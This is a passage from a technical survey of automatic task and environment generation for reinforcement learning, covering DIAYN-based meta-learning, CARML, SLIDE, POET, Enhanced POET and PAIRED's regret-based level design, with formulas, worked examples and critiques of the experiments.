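The practical method satisfies these conditions only loosely. Covering every state equally would take at least one code per state, but the experiments used 20 or 50 codes in continuous spaces. DIAYN also scores every state in an episode, and its mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the code. An ant with two codes can come close to the one-bit maximum by standing one metre to the left for one code and one metre to the right for the other. After that, only the bonus for random actions encourages further exploration.

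The assumption that the agent has no memory also matters, because an agent that tried the n states in random order without repeats would need only (n + 1)/2 episodes on average.

Gupta and colleagues extend the argument to other rewards by treating a task as reproducing one exact trajectory. Uniform exploration again has the best worst-case performance, but it can be very slow. Four actions over five steps can produce 1,024 trajectories, so finding the right one would take up to 1,024 episodes on average. They acknowledge that a different strategy may be better when the agent can learn about the task from intermediate rewards.

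*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows that each skill learned by maximizing mutual information is optimal for some reward function, but that under a mild condition there are at most as many distinct skills as states. Far more policies can be optimal for some reward, up to the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. An environment with ten states and four actions therefore yields at most ten skills, but up to about a million policies that a future task might require. Picking the best learned skill for a new reward will often give a poor result.

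They also proved that the average of the skills' state distributions is the best starting point for adapting to the worst-case reward, if moving away from that starting point is penalized. This is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' decision to train a starting point. However, the proof assumes that an agent can directly adjust how often it visits each state, whereas MAML can only adjust network weights.

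### Results with the point, the half-cheetah and the ant

Gupta and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. A point had to move to given positions on a plane, the half-cheetah had to run at given speeds, and the ant had to walk to given positions. DIAYN generated 50 tasks for the point and 20 for each of the others. The agents then learned 20 evaluation tasks they had not seen, with three random seeds. The paper reports the results as learning curves.

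In all three environments, agents pre-trained with MAML on DIAYN tasks learned faster than agents starting from scratch. They also did better than agents given two other forms of pre-training without task rewards. One used VIME, which rewards a policy for exploring unfamiliar states, and the other fine-tuned the best DIAYN skill on the new task. The advantage therefore seems to come from practice at adapting as well as from exploration and useful skills.

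Gupta and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with a network with random weights, so that each code rewarded an arbitrary pattern of states. After practising on these tasks, the point and the ant still learned faster than they did from scratch, although DIAYN tasks helped more in the complex environments. This weakens the case for mutual information, because part of the benefit apparently comes from practising any varied set of rewards with the same body in the same surroundings.

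MAML was also run on tasks designed by hand to match the evaluation tasks. The point agent learned faster at first with these than with DIAYN tasks, but performance was similar after 100 steps. The half-cheetah trained on DIAYN tasks also caught up quickly, while the ant continued to do better with the handmade tasks. Handmade tasks that did not match the evaluation often led to worse results than DIAYN tasks, so automatic design is most attractive when a designer cannot predict what the agent will have to do.

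The generated tasks did not fully cover the evaluation tasks, and many rewarded irrelevant behaviour such as jumping or falling over. The agents still adapted to rewards from a different distribution. This is evidence against the objection that generators only help with tasks like those in training, at least when the reward changes.

### Updating the tasks as the agent learns

Gupta and colleagues generated all their tasks before meta-learning began, so the tasks could not change as the agent improved. Jabri, Hsu and colleagues presented CARML in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2019). CARML alternates between generating tasks and learning them, and works from camera images instead of exact positions and speeds.

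Each round starts with a store of 1,000 trajectories, the sequences of states the agent has visited. CARML sorts them into 16 overlapping groups by fitting a statistical model, and each group z becomes a task with the reward

r_z(s) = λ log q(s|z) − log q(s).

Here q(s|z) is how common state s is in group z, and q(s) is how common it is in the whole store. The reward is high for states that are common in the group but rare overall. With λ = 0, the reward depends only on how rare the state is overall. With λ = 1, it has the same form as DIAYN's reward. Jabri and colleagues set λ to 0.99 in their main experiments.

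The agent is a recurrent network that adapts through its memory. It practises each task for four episodes. CARML adds the new trajectories to the store and sorts it again after 500 updates. Five such rounds use about a million episodes. The tasks gradually become more structured, and new ones appear as the agent reaches new places.

Jabri and colleagues tested CARML in ViZDoom, a game platform, using a first-person view of a room containing five objects. The agent could turn or move forward, and the test reward depended on its distance from one object. After four episodes, or 200 steps, without changing its weights, the agent succeeded in up to 71% of tests when the objects and their positions were fixed, and up to 59% when both varied and the target objects had not appeared in training. Agents trained from scratch, or pre-trained to seek novelty, needed over 100 times as many steps to reach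 the same level on a single task.

To see what the alternation contributed, the researchers tried finding all the skills first and starting meta-learning afterwards, as Gupta and colleagues had done. The resulting tasks were sometimes varied and well structured, but the agent had more difficulty learning them from scratch. In another variant, only a discriminator defined the tasks. The agent settled on a few behaviours that were easy to tell apart in the images, and it did worse on the test tasks. Later rounds of the full method gave better results than earlier ones.

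The agent still sometimes stopped just before the target object to keep collecting the reward for being close. Results were weaker for a simulated robot arm that had to push an object to a goal. Jabri and colleagues attribute this partly to a larger gap between the generated tasks and the test tasks.

CARML also needed some information about the test tasks, because Jabri and colleagues used ten additional tasks with handmade rewards to choose which version of the agent to test. It used a million episodes, compared with about 400,000 for meta-learning directly on the handmade test tasks. Writing rewards by hand therefore takes less training time when a designer can write suitable ones.

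### Generating objects and goals

Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Generalizable Skills via Automated Generation of Diverse Tasks*, applied mutual information to a generator that changes more than the reward. Their method, SLIDE, starts with a simulator whose tasks depend on a list of parameters w, such as the size of an object and its destination. For each code z, the generator produces a probability distribution over w, and one skill trains on tasks drawn from it. Training adjusts the generator to maximise

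I(τ; z) + H(w|z) + expected return,

where τ is the robot's trajectory. The first term favours tasks that require recognisably different behaviour for each code. The second favours variety among the tasks for a single code, so that a pushing skill, for instance, has to work with boxes of different sizes. The third keeps the tasks feasible for the current skill.

Fang and colleagues tested SLIDE with a simulated robot arm at a table. The arm pushed objects to destinations in one set of tasks, which had 15 parameters, and tidied them onto or under racks in another, which had 12. SLIDE learned 64 skills, and a second policy then learned to choose among them for each target task while the skills continued to train. Over five runs, this gave higher average returns on every target task than training from scratch, DIAYN or skills trained on tasks drawn uniformly from the parameter space.

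DIAYN mostly taught the arm to move its gripper to different places without touching the objects, because this was enough to make the skills distinguishable. On one pushing task, removing any term from SLIDE's objective lowered the return by 0.1 to 0.3. Removing the term for variety within each code lowered it the most, because each skill then overfitted to a very specific scene.

SLIDE is open to the usual objection that a designer has to build the parameterised simulator and write the reward function. Its target tasks also came from the same parameter space as the generated ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that future work could generate the rewards as well.

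### Familiar dynamics and familiar states

Gupta and colleagues assume that test tasks have the same dynamics as the training environment. Their method depends on this because, without information about future rewards, practice and test share only the dynamics. A simulated ant that has practised only on a dry floor can learn to move across that floor, but this practice doesn't train it to walk on ice.

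CARML's varied rooms and the grid worlds in which Pappalardo trained ULEE provide more than one environment. But human-written programs produced that variety, and the learned part of each system generated only goals or rewards.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem in behaviour foundation models, a newer family of methods that train a policy for many possible rewards without being given any in advance. In a grid world whose cells could be shuffled, the models adapted to new rewards after training on a single layout, but their performance collapsed when they trained on several.

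The researchers then trained a simulated humanoid to follow recorded human movements. In tests within the training distribution, a model trained without disturbances averaged a joint-position error of 117.2. A model trained with varying wind and gravity averaged 132.7, apparently because it averaged its actions over conditions it could not identify. Adding a network that inferred the conditions from recent states and actions reduced the error to 121.5. Under wind and gravity outside the training range, the three models had errors of 194.7, 151.6 and 145.9, respectively. Training with varied dynamics therefore helped with unfamiliar conditions, and inferring the conditions helped a little more, but someone still had to vary the wind and gravity during training.

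The codes are also limited to behaviour the agent can already produce. DIAYN's discriminator is trained only on states that some skill has visited, so if no skill takes the ant through a doorway, no code can reliably reward it for reaching the next room. CARML can extend its range of tasks each round, but it bases them only on places the agent has reached.

Later methods try to produce skills that cover more ground. *COLLIE* (2026) describes several that add separate exploration or reward reaching a wide range of states. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes others that replace mutual information with a measure based on distance, so that an ant earns more reward when its skills take it to places ten metres apart than one metre apart. A designer can also steer DIAYN by giving the discriminator only part of the state as input. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave it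 only the ant's centre of mass, the skills became more useful for walking to a series of points, but the designer must then choose which part of the state matters, and Goal GAN requires a similar choice. None of these changes gives the agent new terrain, so an ant on a flat floor still cannot practise climbing.

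## POET: evolving terrains together with the agents that cross them

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) generated new courses for a walking robot to cross. They started with BipedalWalker on a flat course. Their program kept creating courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground, trained a separate agent on each, and copied agents from one course to another when this raised the return. They present POET as a step beyond the work of Gupta and colleagues because it creates new environments, although it computes the reward the same way on every course.

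### Open-ended search

Wang and colleagues wanted an open-ended process, one that keeps producing new and more complex results for as long as it runs. Natural evolution is the usual example. For billions of years it has produced new problems, such as reaching the leaves of trees, along with new solutions, such as giraffes.

Computer programs modelled on evolution keep a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly make randomly altered copies of the best ones. Most of these programs settle on one solution or get stuck within days. Stanley, Lehman and Soros complained in *Open-endedness*, a 2017 article published by O'Reilly, that even programs built to keep finding different solutions soon exhaust the possibilities in their search space.

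Part of the problem is that these programs normally prefer candidates that are closer to an objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that this can lead a search into dead ends. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out. Similarly, a robot rewarded for ending up near the exit of a maze may get stuck in a dead end beside it. The intermediate solutions that lead to a goal, which they call stepping stones, need not look like progress towards it.

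Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective and rewards behaviour unlike anything the search has already produced. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours μᵢ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).

The comparison includes the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel when they appeared. A two-legged robot's behaviour can at first count as novel if it falls over in a different way. Once the robot has run out of new ways to fall, it has to stay upright for a while to do something new. In the experiments, novelty search found robots that could solve the mazes in far fewer trials than a search rewarded for approaching the exit. It also produced two-legged robots that walked further.

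Novelty search evolves the robots but keeps the maze fixed. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) evolved the mazes too. It replaced the novelty measure with a minimal criterion for each population, a condition that members must meet to reproduce. A maze qualified if at least one robot could solve it, and a robot qualified if it could solve at least one maze. A single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes and robots that solved them.

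Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, found that evolution stagnated completely when the minimal criterion was extremely strict and also when they relaxed it entirely.

Wang and colleagues identified two weaknesses in Brant and Stanley's method. Once a robot has solved a maze, nothing encourages it to solve the maze better. The method also discards any maze that no current robot can solve, even if one could learn to solve it with a little training, so the mazes become harder only by chance. POET therefore trains every agent on its own course, and it accepts a course if an agent makes some progress on it. It takes the formula for ρ from novelty search, but applies it to the numbers that describe a course rather than to an agent's behaviour.

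### How POET describes a course

POET can vary five features of a course. Stump height, gap width and step height are ranges, and the program draws the size of each obstacle from them. The number of steps in a staircase and the roughness of the ground are single numbers. An obstacle starts at the first value in the table and grows or shrinks by a fixed amount each time the program changes it. Roughness changes by a random amount.

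| Feature | First value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

The program also stores the random seed that sets the obstacles' positions, so each description corresponds to exactly one level. Romac and colleagues treat stumps higher than 3 as impossible for this walker, and the maxima allow higher ones, so the range contains many courses that no agent could cross. POET relies on its minimal criterion to exclude them.

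### Training by evolution strategies

A run begins with one flat course, paired with an agent that has random weights. In each iteration, POET trains every agent for one step on its own course. At longer intervals, it also tries to create new courses and to transfer agents between courses.

POET trains the agents with evolution strategies, or ES, a method that needs only the total return of each episode. To improve an agent with weights θ, the program makes n copies, adds random noise εᵢ to the weights of each, and lets every copy attempt the course. If E(θ + σεᵢ) is the return of copy i and σ sets the size of the noise, the direction in which to change the weights is approximately

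(1/nσ) Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ.

Suppose an agent had a single weight, and the program tried raising and lowering it by 0.1. If the returns were 120 and 100 respectively, the formula would give (120 − 100)/(2 × 0.1) = 100. The result is positive, so the program would raise the weight. POET uses ranks instead of raw returns to reduce the effect of noise.

Each step uses 512 copies, so a population of 20 agents needs 10,240 episodes per iteration. Over the 25,200 iterations of the main runs, training alone takes up to 258 million episodes. Because the copies are independent, the work is easy to spread over hundreds of processors.

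### One course from mutation to admission

A course can reproduce once its agent gets a return of at least 200, which usually means that the agent reaches the end. For example, a hypothetical course with stumps 0.2 to 0.8 high, gaps up to 1.6 wide and a roughness of 1 could reproduce if its agent got a return of 215.

The program picks eligible parents at random and creates 512 children by changing some or all of their parameters. One child of this course has stumps up to 1.0, gaps up to 2.0, and a new seed, which puts its obstacles in different places. The child starts with a copy of its parent's agent.

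The program then applies the minimal criterion, which requires the copied agent to earn between 50 and 300 on the new course. A course on which it earns 130 passes, although the agent needs 230 to count as solving it. Brant and Stanley's method would have discarded that course unless another agent could already solve it. The upper limit is lenient, since a course on which the agent earns 250, and which it has therefore already solved, also passes.

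Next, the program ranks the remaining children by novelty. It compares each child with all active courses and with an archive of earlier ones, and averages the distances to the five most similar. The child differs from its parent by 0.2 in stump height and 0.4 in gap width, a distance of √(0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.45. If the next four distances are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, its novelty is 0.75, and it ranks ahead of a child with a novelty of 0.5. (The paper's main text has the program admit the lowest-scoring children first. The ranking by novelty comes from the detailed pseudocode in its supplement.)

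Finally, the program tests all the current agents on the child, both as they are and after one step of training there. Suppose the best score is 170, from an agent that had been training on a course with high stumps. That agent becomes the child's agent, and the program checks the criterion again. A score of 170 meets it, so the child joins the population. If the agent had earned 310, the program would have dropped the child as too easy. If there are now more than 20 active courses, the program removes the oldest one and its agent. Once the child's agent reaches 200, the child can have children of its own.

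### Transfer between courses

Transfers continue after a course has joined the population. At regular intervals, POET tests the agents from all other courses on each course, again both directly and after one training step. If the best of them beats the course's current agent, a copy replaces it, and the original stays on its own course.

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which training on a child course led to a better gait on its parent. On the first course, which was flat, the agent learned to move forward in a crouch. This worked well enough that further training did not make it stand up. At iteration 400, POET created a child course with small stumps, where the crouching agent often stumbled. Over several hundred iterations, the child's agent learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET copied this agent back to the flat course, where it developed a faster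 gait that used less energy.

Wang and colleagues also trained the original crouching agent on the flat course for 3,000 iterations without transfers. Its gait never changed substantially, and it reached a return of 309, while the upright agent reached 349 with the same amount of computation. Both returns are well above 230, so the transfer improved the solution to a course the agent could already cross.

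### Tests against direct training and a fixed curriculum

Wang and colleagues first tested whether ES alone could solve courses that POET had created and solved. On each course, they trained new agents from scratch in five runs of up to 16,000 steps, twice as many as earlier work had used for the same walker. The best returns were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on a course with high stumps, 24.0 on one with very large downward steps, and 19.2 on one that mixed gaps and stumps.

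The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, because the penalty for falling is 100 points. Earlier work had used ES successfully on the standard hard version of BipedalWalker, so ES was not simply too weak for the walker.

The second test used a curriculum that led from flat ground to a chosen target course. At each stage, every obstacle parameter either stayed the same or rose by one mutation step, until it reached the target's value. The agent moved to the next stage when its return reached 200. For this test, POET ran three times for 25,200 iterations with gaps, stumps and rough ground. Each run kept 20 active courses and took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

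Wang and colleagues graded courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide, and a roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values in the standard hard version are 2, 3 and 1. A course that meets one condition is "challenging", two "very challenging", and all three "extremely challenging". After creating a course, POET took an average of 638 iterations to solve it if it was challenging, 1,180 if it was very challenging, and 2,178 if it was extremely challenging.

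The experiment used 18 targets from the three POET runs, six at each grade, and tried the curriculum five times on each. The curriculum often solved the challenging targets but fell short on the two harder grades, by a larger margin at the highest. It had the same number of training steps as POET had spent on the target and its direct line of ancestors. This makes the comparison fair for a single path, but POET had to maintain a whole population to find that path, and the budget did not include training on courses outside it.

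Wang and colleagues then ran POET three more times without transfers. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses, and the courses they did solve covered much less of the range of possible terrains. There were only three runs of each kind, but the difference is large enough to make a good case that transfer matters.

The number of transfers is weaker evidence, because a candidate needed only one better score to replace the resident agent, and scores vary by chance. In each of the three original runs, courses received about 19,000 rounds of candidates, and a candidate replaced the resident agent in 53.6%, 49.3% and 48.9% of those rounds.

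### Enhanced POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) addressed two limits of the original POET in *Enhanced POET*. POET could build only the obstacles on its list, and its measure of novelty worked only because every course was described by the same few numerical parameters. A richer way of describing terrain needed a different measure of novelty, so they developed that first.

#### Novelty from the ranking of agents

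The new measure compares how well different agents do on a course. If the agents rank differently on a new course than on existing ones, the new course probably requires a different skill.

The calculation takes three steps. First, the program tests all current and archived agents on the course. It then clips very low and very high scores to fixed limits, because differences between two agents that both fail badly, or both succeed easily, provide little information about what agents could learn from the course. Finally, it replaces the scores with ranks spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) describes this as a round-robin tournament of agents.

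With five agents, the ranks are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose agent A5 walks with one leg raised, an example from Wang and colleagues. This wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. The scores below are invented.

| Agent | Flat course, score | Flat course, rank | Stump course, score | Stump course, rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 290 | 0.5 | 130 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
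| A2 | 270 | 0.25 | 110 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A3 | 240 | 0 | 90 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A4 | 200 | −0.25 | 60 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| A5 | 150 | −0.5 | 180 | 0.5 | −1 |

The distance between the two courses is √(4 × 0.25² + 1²), or about 1.12. If all five agents scored 20 points less on a gentle slope than on flat ground but kept the same order, the slope's distance from the flat course would be 0, however different the two looked. As before, the novelty of a course is its average distance from the five most similar courses.

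The measure doesn't use any information about stumps or gaps, so it could be used with a different robot or a different kind of environment. But it depends on which agents are in the population. If none of them walked with a raised leg, the stump course might look like a harder version of the flat one.

To find out what was lost by making the measure more general, Wang and colleagues used it with the original obstacles. POET reached the same variety and difficulty as with the handmade measure but needed 82.4% more training steps. They consider this increase reasonable, since the handmade measure was designed for exactly these obstacles and could not be used with the terrain they wanted to add.

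#### A stricter rule for transfers

The original transfers took a lot of computation because every candidate first received a training step on the new course. With 20 courses, each testing 19 outside agents for 512 episodes, one round takes nearly 195,000 episodes. Under the new rule, a candidate must first beat the best of the resident agent's last five scores without any training. If it does, it receives a training step and must then beat the same score again.

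With this rule, POET produced equally varied and difficult courses using 79.7% of the original computation. The share of rounds that ended in a replacement fell from 50.4% to 22.3%. Since this happened without hurting the results, many of the earlier replacements probably came from lucky scores or made no lasting difference. The training step was still necessary, because POET did poorly when the researchers removed it altogether.

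#### Terrain drawn by evolving networks

Enhanced POET generates each course with a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network, which takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. The nodes can apply functions such as a sine or a square, so a small network can produce waves, slopes and jagged hills.

The program mutates these networks with an existing method called NEAT, which changes their weights and can add or remove nodes and connections. Early networks are tiny and produce flat or sloping ground, but later ones can be larger and produce more intricate terrain. In principle, a large enough network can produce any landscape. These courses no longer share a fixed list of parameters, so the program can compare them only by how the agents rank on each one.

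### Fifteen targets

The main runs of Enhanced POET lasted 60,000 iterations with 40 active courses. Each took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or 216,000 core-hours.

Wang and colleagues took three targets from each of five POET runs: one from the first tenth of the courses POET had solved, one from the middle and one from the last tenth. Each time they chose the course with the lowest initial score. They tried to solve these 15 targets with ES and with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They used each algorithm directly on the target and also with a curriculum that started from flat ground and raised the target's hills in steps of 2% of their full height. They made five attempts per target with each of the four combinations, for a total of 300 attempts.

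Each control had as many simulation steps as POET had used for the target and its ancestors, including the transfer tests on those courses. The controls could solve early targets but did much worse than POET on the middle and late ones. Neither ES nor PPO solved any late target when trained on it directly. PPO's failure suggests that getting stuck in front of obstacles is not unique to ES, a question the first paper had left open.

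### When new courses run out

An open-ended system has no final score, so Wang and colleagues proposed counting the novel environments it has created and solved. An environment counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the agents the run had produced up to that point, and if an agent later solved it.

By this count, the original POET kept up with Enhanced POET at first but levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET kept rising almost steadily for all 60,000 iterations, with a slight slowdown after 30,000. The figures are medians over five runs. Runs in the first paper lasted only 25,200 iterations, so they would hardly have shown the plateau.

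Wang and colleagues conclude that the original version ran out of new courses because its list of obstacles was too short. This is plausible, but the comparison changed the terrain, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together, so it does not isolate the cause. They attribute the slowdown in Enhanced POET to harder courses, which need more training before they can reproduce. They expect Enhanced POET to run out eventually too, because the walker can physically cross only a limited number of obstacle courses.

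Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, suspected that the agents' networks were also too small. They reran Enhanced POET with 20 active courses instead of 40. With the usual network of two 40-node layers, the count of new courses solved grew more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. With two 20-node layers, the count was much lower throughout. They also used NEAT to train agents whose networks could grow, and the best version of these agents kept solving new courses at a steady rate.

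The smaller fixed network's poor result supports their explanation. But the best growing networks had fewer nodes than the fixed ones for most of the run, so size cannot be the whole reason for their success. The growing networks also used a different training method and many more evaluations. Nasir and colleagues ran each version only twice, because a single run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours.

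The count is an imperfect way to compare systems because whether a course counts depends on the agents in the same run. A system that trains its agents poorly can get credit for courses that another system's agents would find easy.

### Choosing targets afterwards

In both papers, the targets were courses that POET had already solved, so its success rate on them was necessarily 100% and the other methods could at best equal it. The second paper also picked the courses with the lowest initial scores, which favours targets that are hard to learn from scratch. The tests show that POET solves some courses that direct training does not, but they can't show how many courses POET would never reach and direct training would solve.

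Wang and colleagues answer that an open-ended algorithm has no preset target, so some of the analysis has to come afterwards. They acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee a solution to any particular course. In the second paper, they respond to an imagined sceptic's objection that POET is little better than a random walk through possible problems. They say its agents learned meaningful skills, such as crossing ground as irregular as a dried lava flow and bracing for a landing after a long fall, and that no other method they tried could teach these from scratch. They also argue that nobody can know in advance which stepping stones a distant achievement requires. Microwave ovens, for instance, came from radar research, not from attempts to heat food.

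This is a good reason not to give POET a target during training, but a weaker reason not to test it on independent courses afterwards. Portelas and colleagues used a test set spread evenly over the parameter range, and POET's agents could have been tested the same way. Still, ES's failure on the late targets is informative even though the targets were selected, because POET solved them with the same algorithm. The difference must come from the other courses and the transfers, or from the extra computation used for the population.

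The comparisons also provide little evidence about other adaptive curricula, because both curricula that Wang and colleagues tested followed a fixed path to the target, without measuring the agent's progress or returning to easier courses. The program in the experiments by Portelas and colleagues could do both. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) later reports that a method called ACCEL finds levels of comparable complexity with a fraction of POET's computation, and trains one agent for all of them.

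### Specialists

POET produces a collection of agents, each trained for one course. In the second paper, Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 courses of a run on all 80. Agents mostly failed on courses created much later than their own, as expected, since those were usually harder. They also had limited success on earlier courses. No agent could solve most of the 80.

The design encourages this because an agent trains on only one level, with a fixed seed, at any given time. The CoinRun experiments showed how poorly agents generalise from a small number of levels. A POET agent has usually inherited weights from agents trained on other courses, but its training doesn't reward it for remembering those courses. Someone who wanted to use POET's agents on a new course would have to know which one to choose. Wang and colleagues suggested combining several courses into one task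 and adding up the scores, but did not test this.

Neither of their papers tested a single agent on courses from outside that agent's own run. Zhou and Vanschoren (2022) came closer in *Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills*. They adapted Enhanced POET to a simulated six-legged robot with 18 joints on three-dimensional terrain, then tested trained agents on 32 terrains from a separate run. Each agent attempted every terrain five times. The table gives the success rates for Enhanced POET, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm.

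| Training method | Easy terrains | Medium terrains | Hard terrains | All terrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72% | 26% | 0% | 36% |
| SAC | 78% | 40% | 0% | 43% |
| Enhanced POET | 91% | 79% | 0% | 64% |

An agent trained with Enhanced POET can evidently cope with terrain it has not seen. However, the same generator produced both its training terrains and the test terrains. PPO and SAC trained only on simpler bowl-shaped terrain, so their lower scores may be due to their training terrain rather than the algorithms. Adding agents trained with SAC to the population raised the overall success rate to 66% and the rate on hard terrains to 3%.

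Nasir and colleagues took the 20 latest courses from each of four methods and, for each course, the latest agent that could solve it. They tested each method's agents on the 60 courses from the other three methods. The best version of their method left 10% of those courses unsolved, counting a score of 200 as a solution. This test is broader than the one with 80 courses from a single run, but it used a group of agents, and all four methods generated their terrain with the same kind of network.

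### How much POET can change

POET goes further than the goal and reward generators because it can add new gaps and hills to the terrain during training. It also shifts its own training distribution towards harder courses, so the designer does not have to know in advance what a walker can cross.

In return, POET needs more control over the environment than those methods do. The simulator has to build hundreds of new courses on request and repeatedly start any agent at the beginning of any course. Generating terrain with networks removed the need to list the obstacles, but the networks still set only the height of the ground, so they cannot make the ground slippery or weaken a motor. The robot's body is also fixed, which limits how wide a gap it can jump. Wang and colleagues proposed evolving the body and the reward as well.

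*Habitats* (2026) takes up the second of these ideas by evolving the rewards of a population of agents. The agents are rewarded for patterns of numbers, such as a descending run of even numbers. As in POET, one agent can replace another by doing better at the other's task. In one run, a generalist displaced several specialists and the population shrank, but new rewards later restored a broad range of specialists. Other work has changed how POET describes its environments. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists LLM-POET, in which a language model generates the environments.

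## Choosing environments by regret

POET excludes impossible courses using limits that Wang and colleagues chose for one walker and one reward, and it produces a separate agent for each course. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) set out to train a single general agent on generated levels without such limits. They score a level by regret, the best achievable return on the level minus the agent's return. An impossible level has a regret of 0 because no policy could have done better.

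### Leaving parameters free

Dennis and colleagues call the problem unsupervised environment design. A designer supplies an environment with some parameters left open, such as a maze in which the positions of the walls, goal and agent are not fixed. An algorithm repeatedly sets these parameters to produce levels from which the current agent can learn. The aim is to train one policy that does well on every solvable level the parameters allow.

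Formally, the unfinished environment is a tuple ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩. It contains the possible actions A, observations O and states S, a function I that gives the observation for each state, the reward R and the discount factor γ. The new element is Θ, the set of possible parameter settings. The transition function T determines what happens next from the state, the action and the setting θ. Fixing θ gives a level, and V^θ(π) is the expected return of policy π on that level. The setting may change at every step, for example if it describes forces that push a moving robot.

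A method for designing environments is then a rule that takes the current policy and returns a probability distribution over settings. Domain randomisation returns the same uniform distribution for every policy. A minimax adversary, an idea from earlier work on robust control, returns the setting on which the agent does worst:

θ = argmin V^θ(π).

Rewarding the adversary for lowering the agent's return is meant to make the agent practise its weaknesses, but impossible levels lower the return most reliably. In a maze, the adversary therefore learns to wall off the goal.

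Suppose an agent gets a return of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, and a second agent attempts the same levels. The difference between their returns can be used to estimate regret.

| Level | Agent's return | Second agent's return | Minimax adversary's payoff | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Solved only by the second agent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

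At first, the minimax adversary gets the same payoff from the third level as from the impossible one. If the agent learns to solve the third level by training on it, that payoff drops to −1, while the payoff from the impossible level stays at 0. The adversary therefore ends up choosing impossible levels. A generator that maximises regret chooses the third level instead, because the second agent has solved it. Once the first agent solves it too, the regret falls to 0 and the generator has to find another level.

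### PAIRED's three players

PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, turns this into a game between three neural networks. The generator builds a level, and the protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is the second agent from the table. The program estimates regret as

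regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return).

If the antagonist's returns are 0, 0.6 and 0.8 and the protagonist's are 0, 0 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The generator uses reinforcement learning to increase this estimate. The two agents can learn from the regret or from their ordinary rewards. Dennis and colleagues used regret for the agents they tested on new mazes, although agents that learned from ordinary rewards solved longer mazes during training.

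Regret is also higher on easy levels than on hard ones if the protagonist fails on both. In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal after M of T steps earns a reward of 1 − 0.9M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.91 for a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.28 for one that takes it 200. If the protagonist solves neither, the generator gets a higher reward for the short maze. As the protagonist learns to solve the short mazes, the generator has to build longer ones.

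### What the guarantee covers

Dennis and colleagues proved that under two conditions the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy, meaning that no other policy has a lower worst-case regret. The three players must be in a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own strategy. The generator and the antagonist must also together be the best response to the protagonist, as if a single opponent controlled both. The game then has two sides with opposite interests, so the standard minimax theorem applies.

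Without the second condition, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. If the antagonist did better on some level, the generator would choose that level, and the protagonist could then improve by copying the antagonist. The guarantee means little if the antagonist is weak. There is also no proof that training reaches an equilibrium.

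Two examples from the paper show why a low worst-case regret is desirable. In the first, policy A returns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B returns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Training against a minimax adversary favours A, because its worst return is 0 and B's is −1. But A's worst regret is 100, compared with 1 for B. In the second, a reliable policy returns 75 on all five levels, while five risky policies each return 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Training on random levels favours the risky policies, which average 80, but their worst regret is 100, compared with 25 for the reliable policy.

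A further theorem gives two conditions under which a minimax-regret policy will succeed on every solvable level. Some policy must be able to do so, and the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of returns within either group. The maze reward does not meet the second condition. Failure earns 0 and success earns anything from 0.1 to nearly 1, so a policy that is slow to solve an easy maze can have more regret than one that fails in a long maze.

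### First tests of PAIRED

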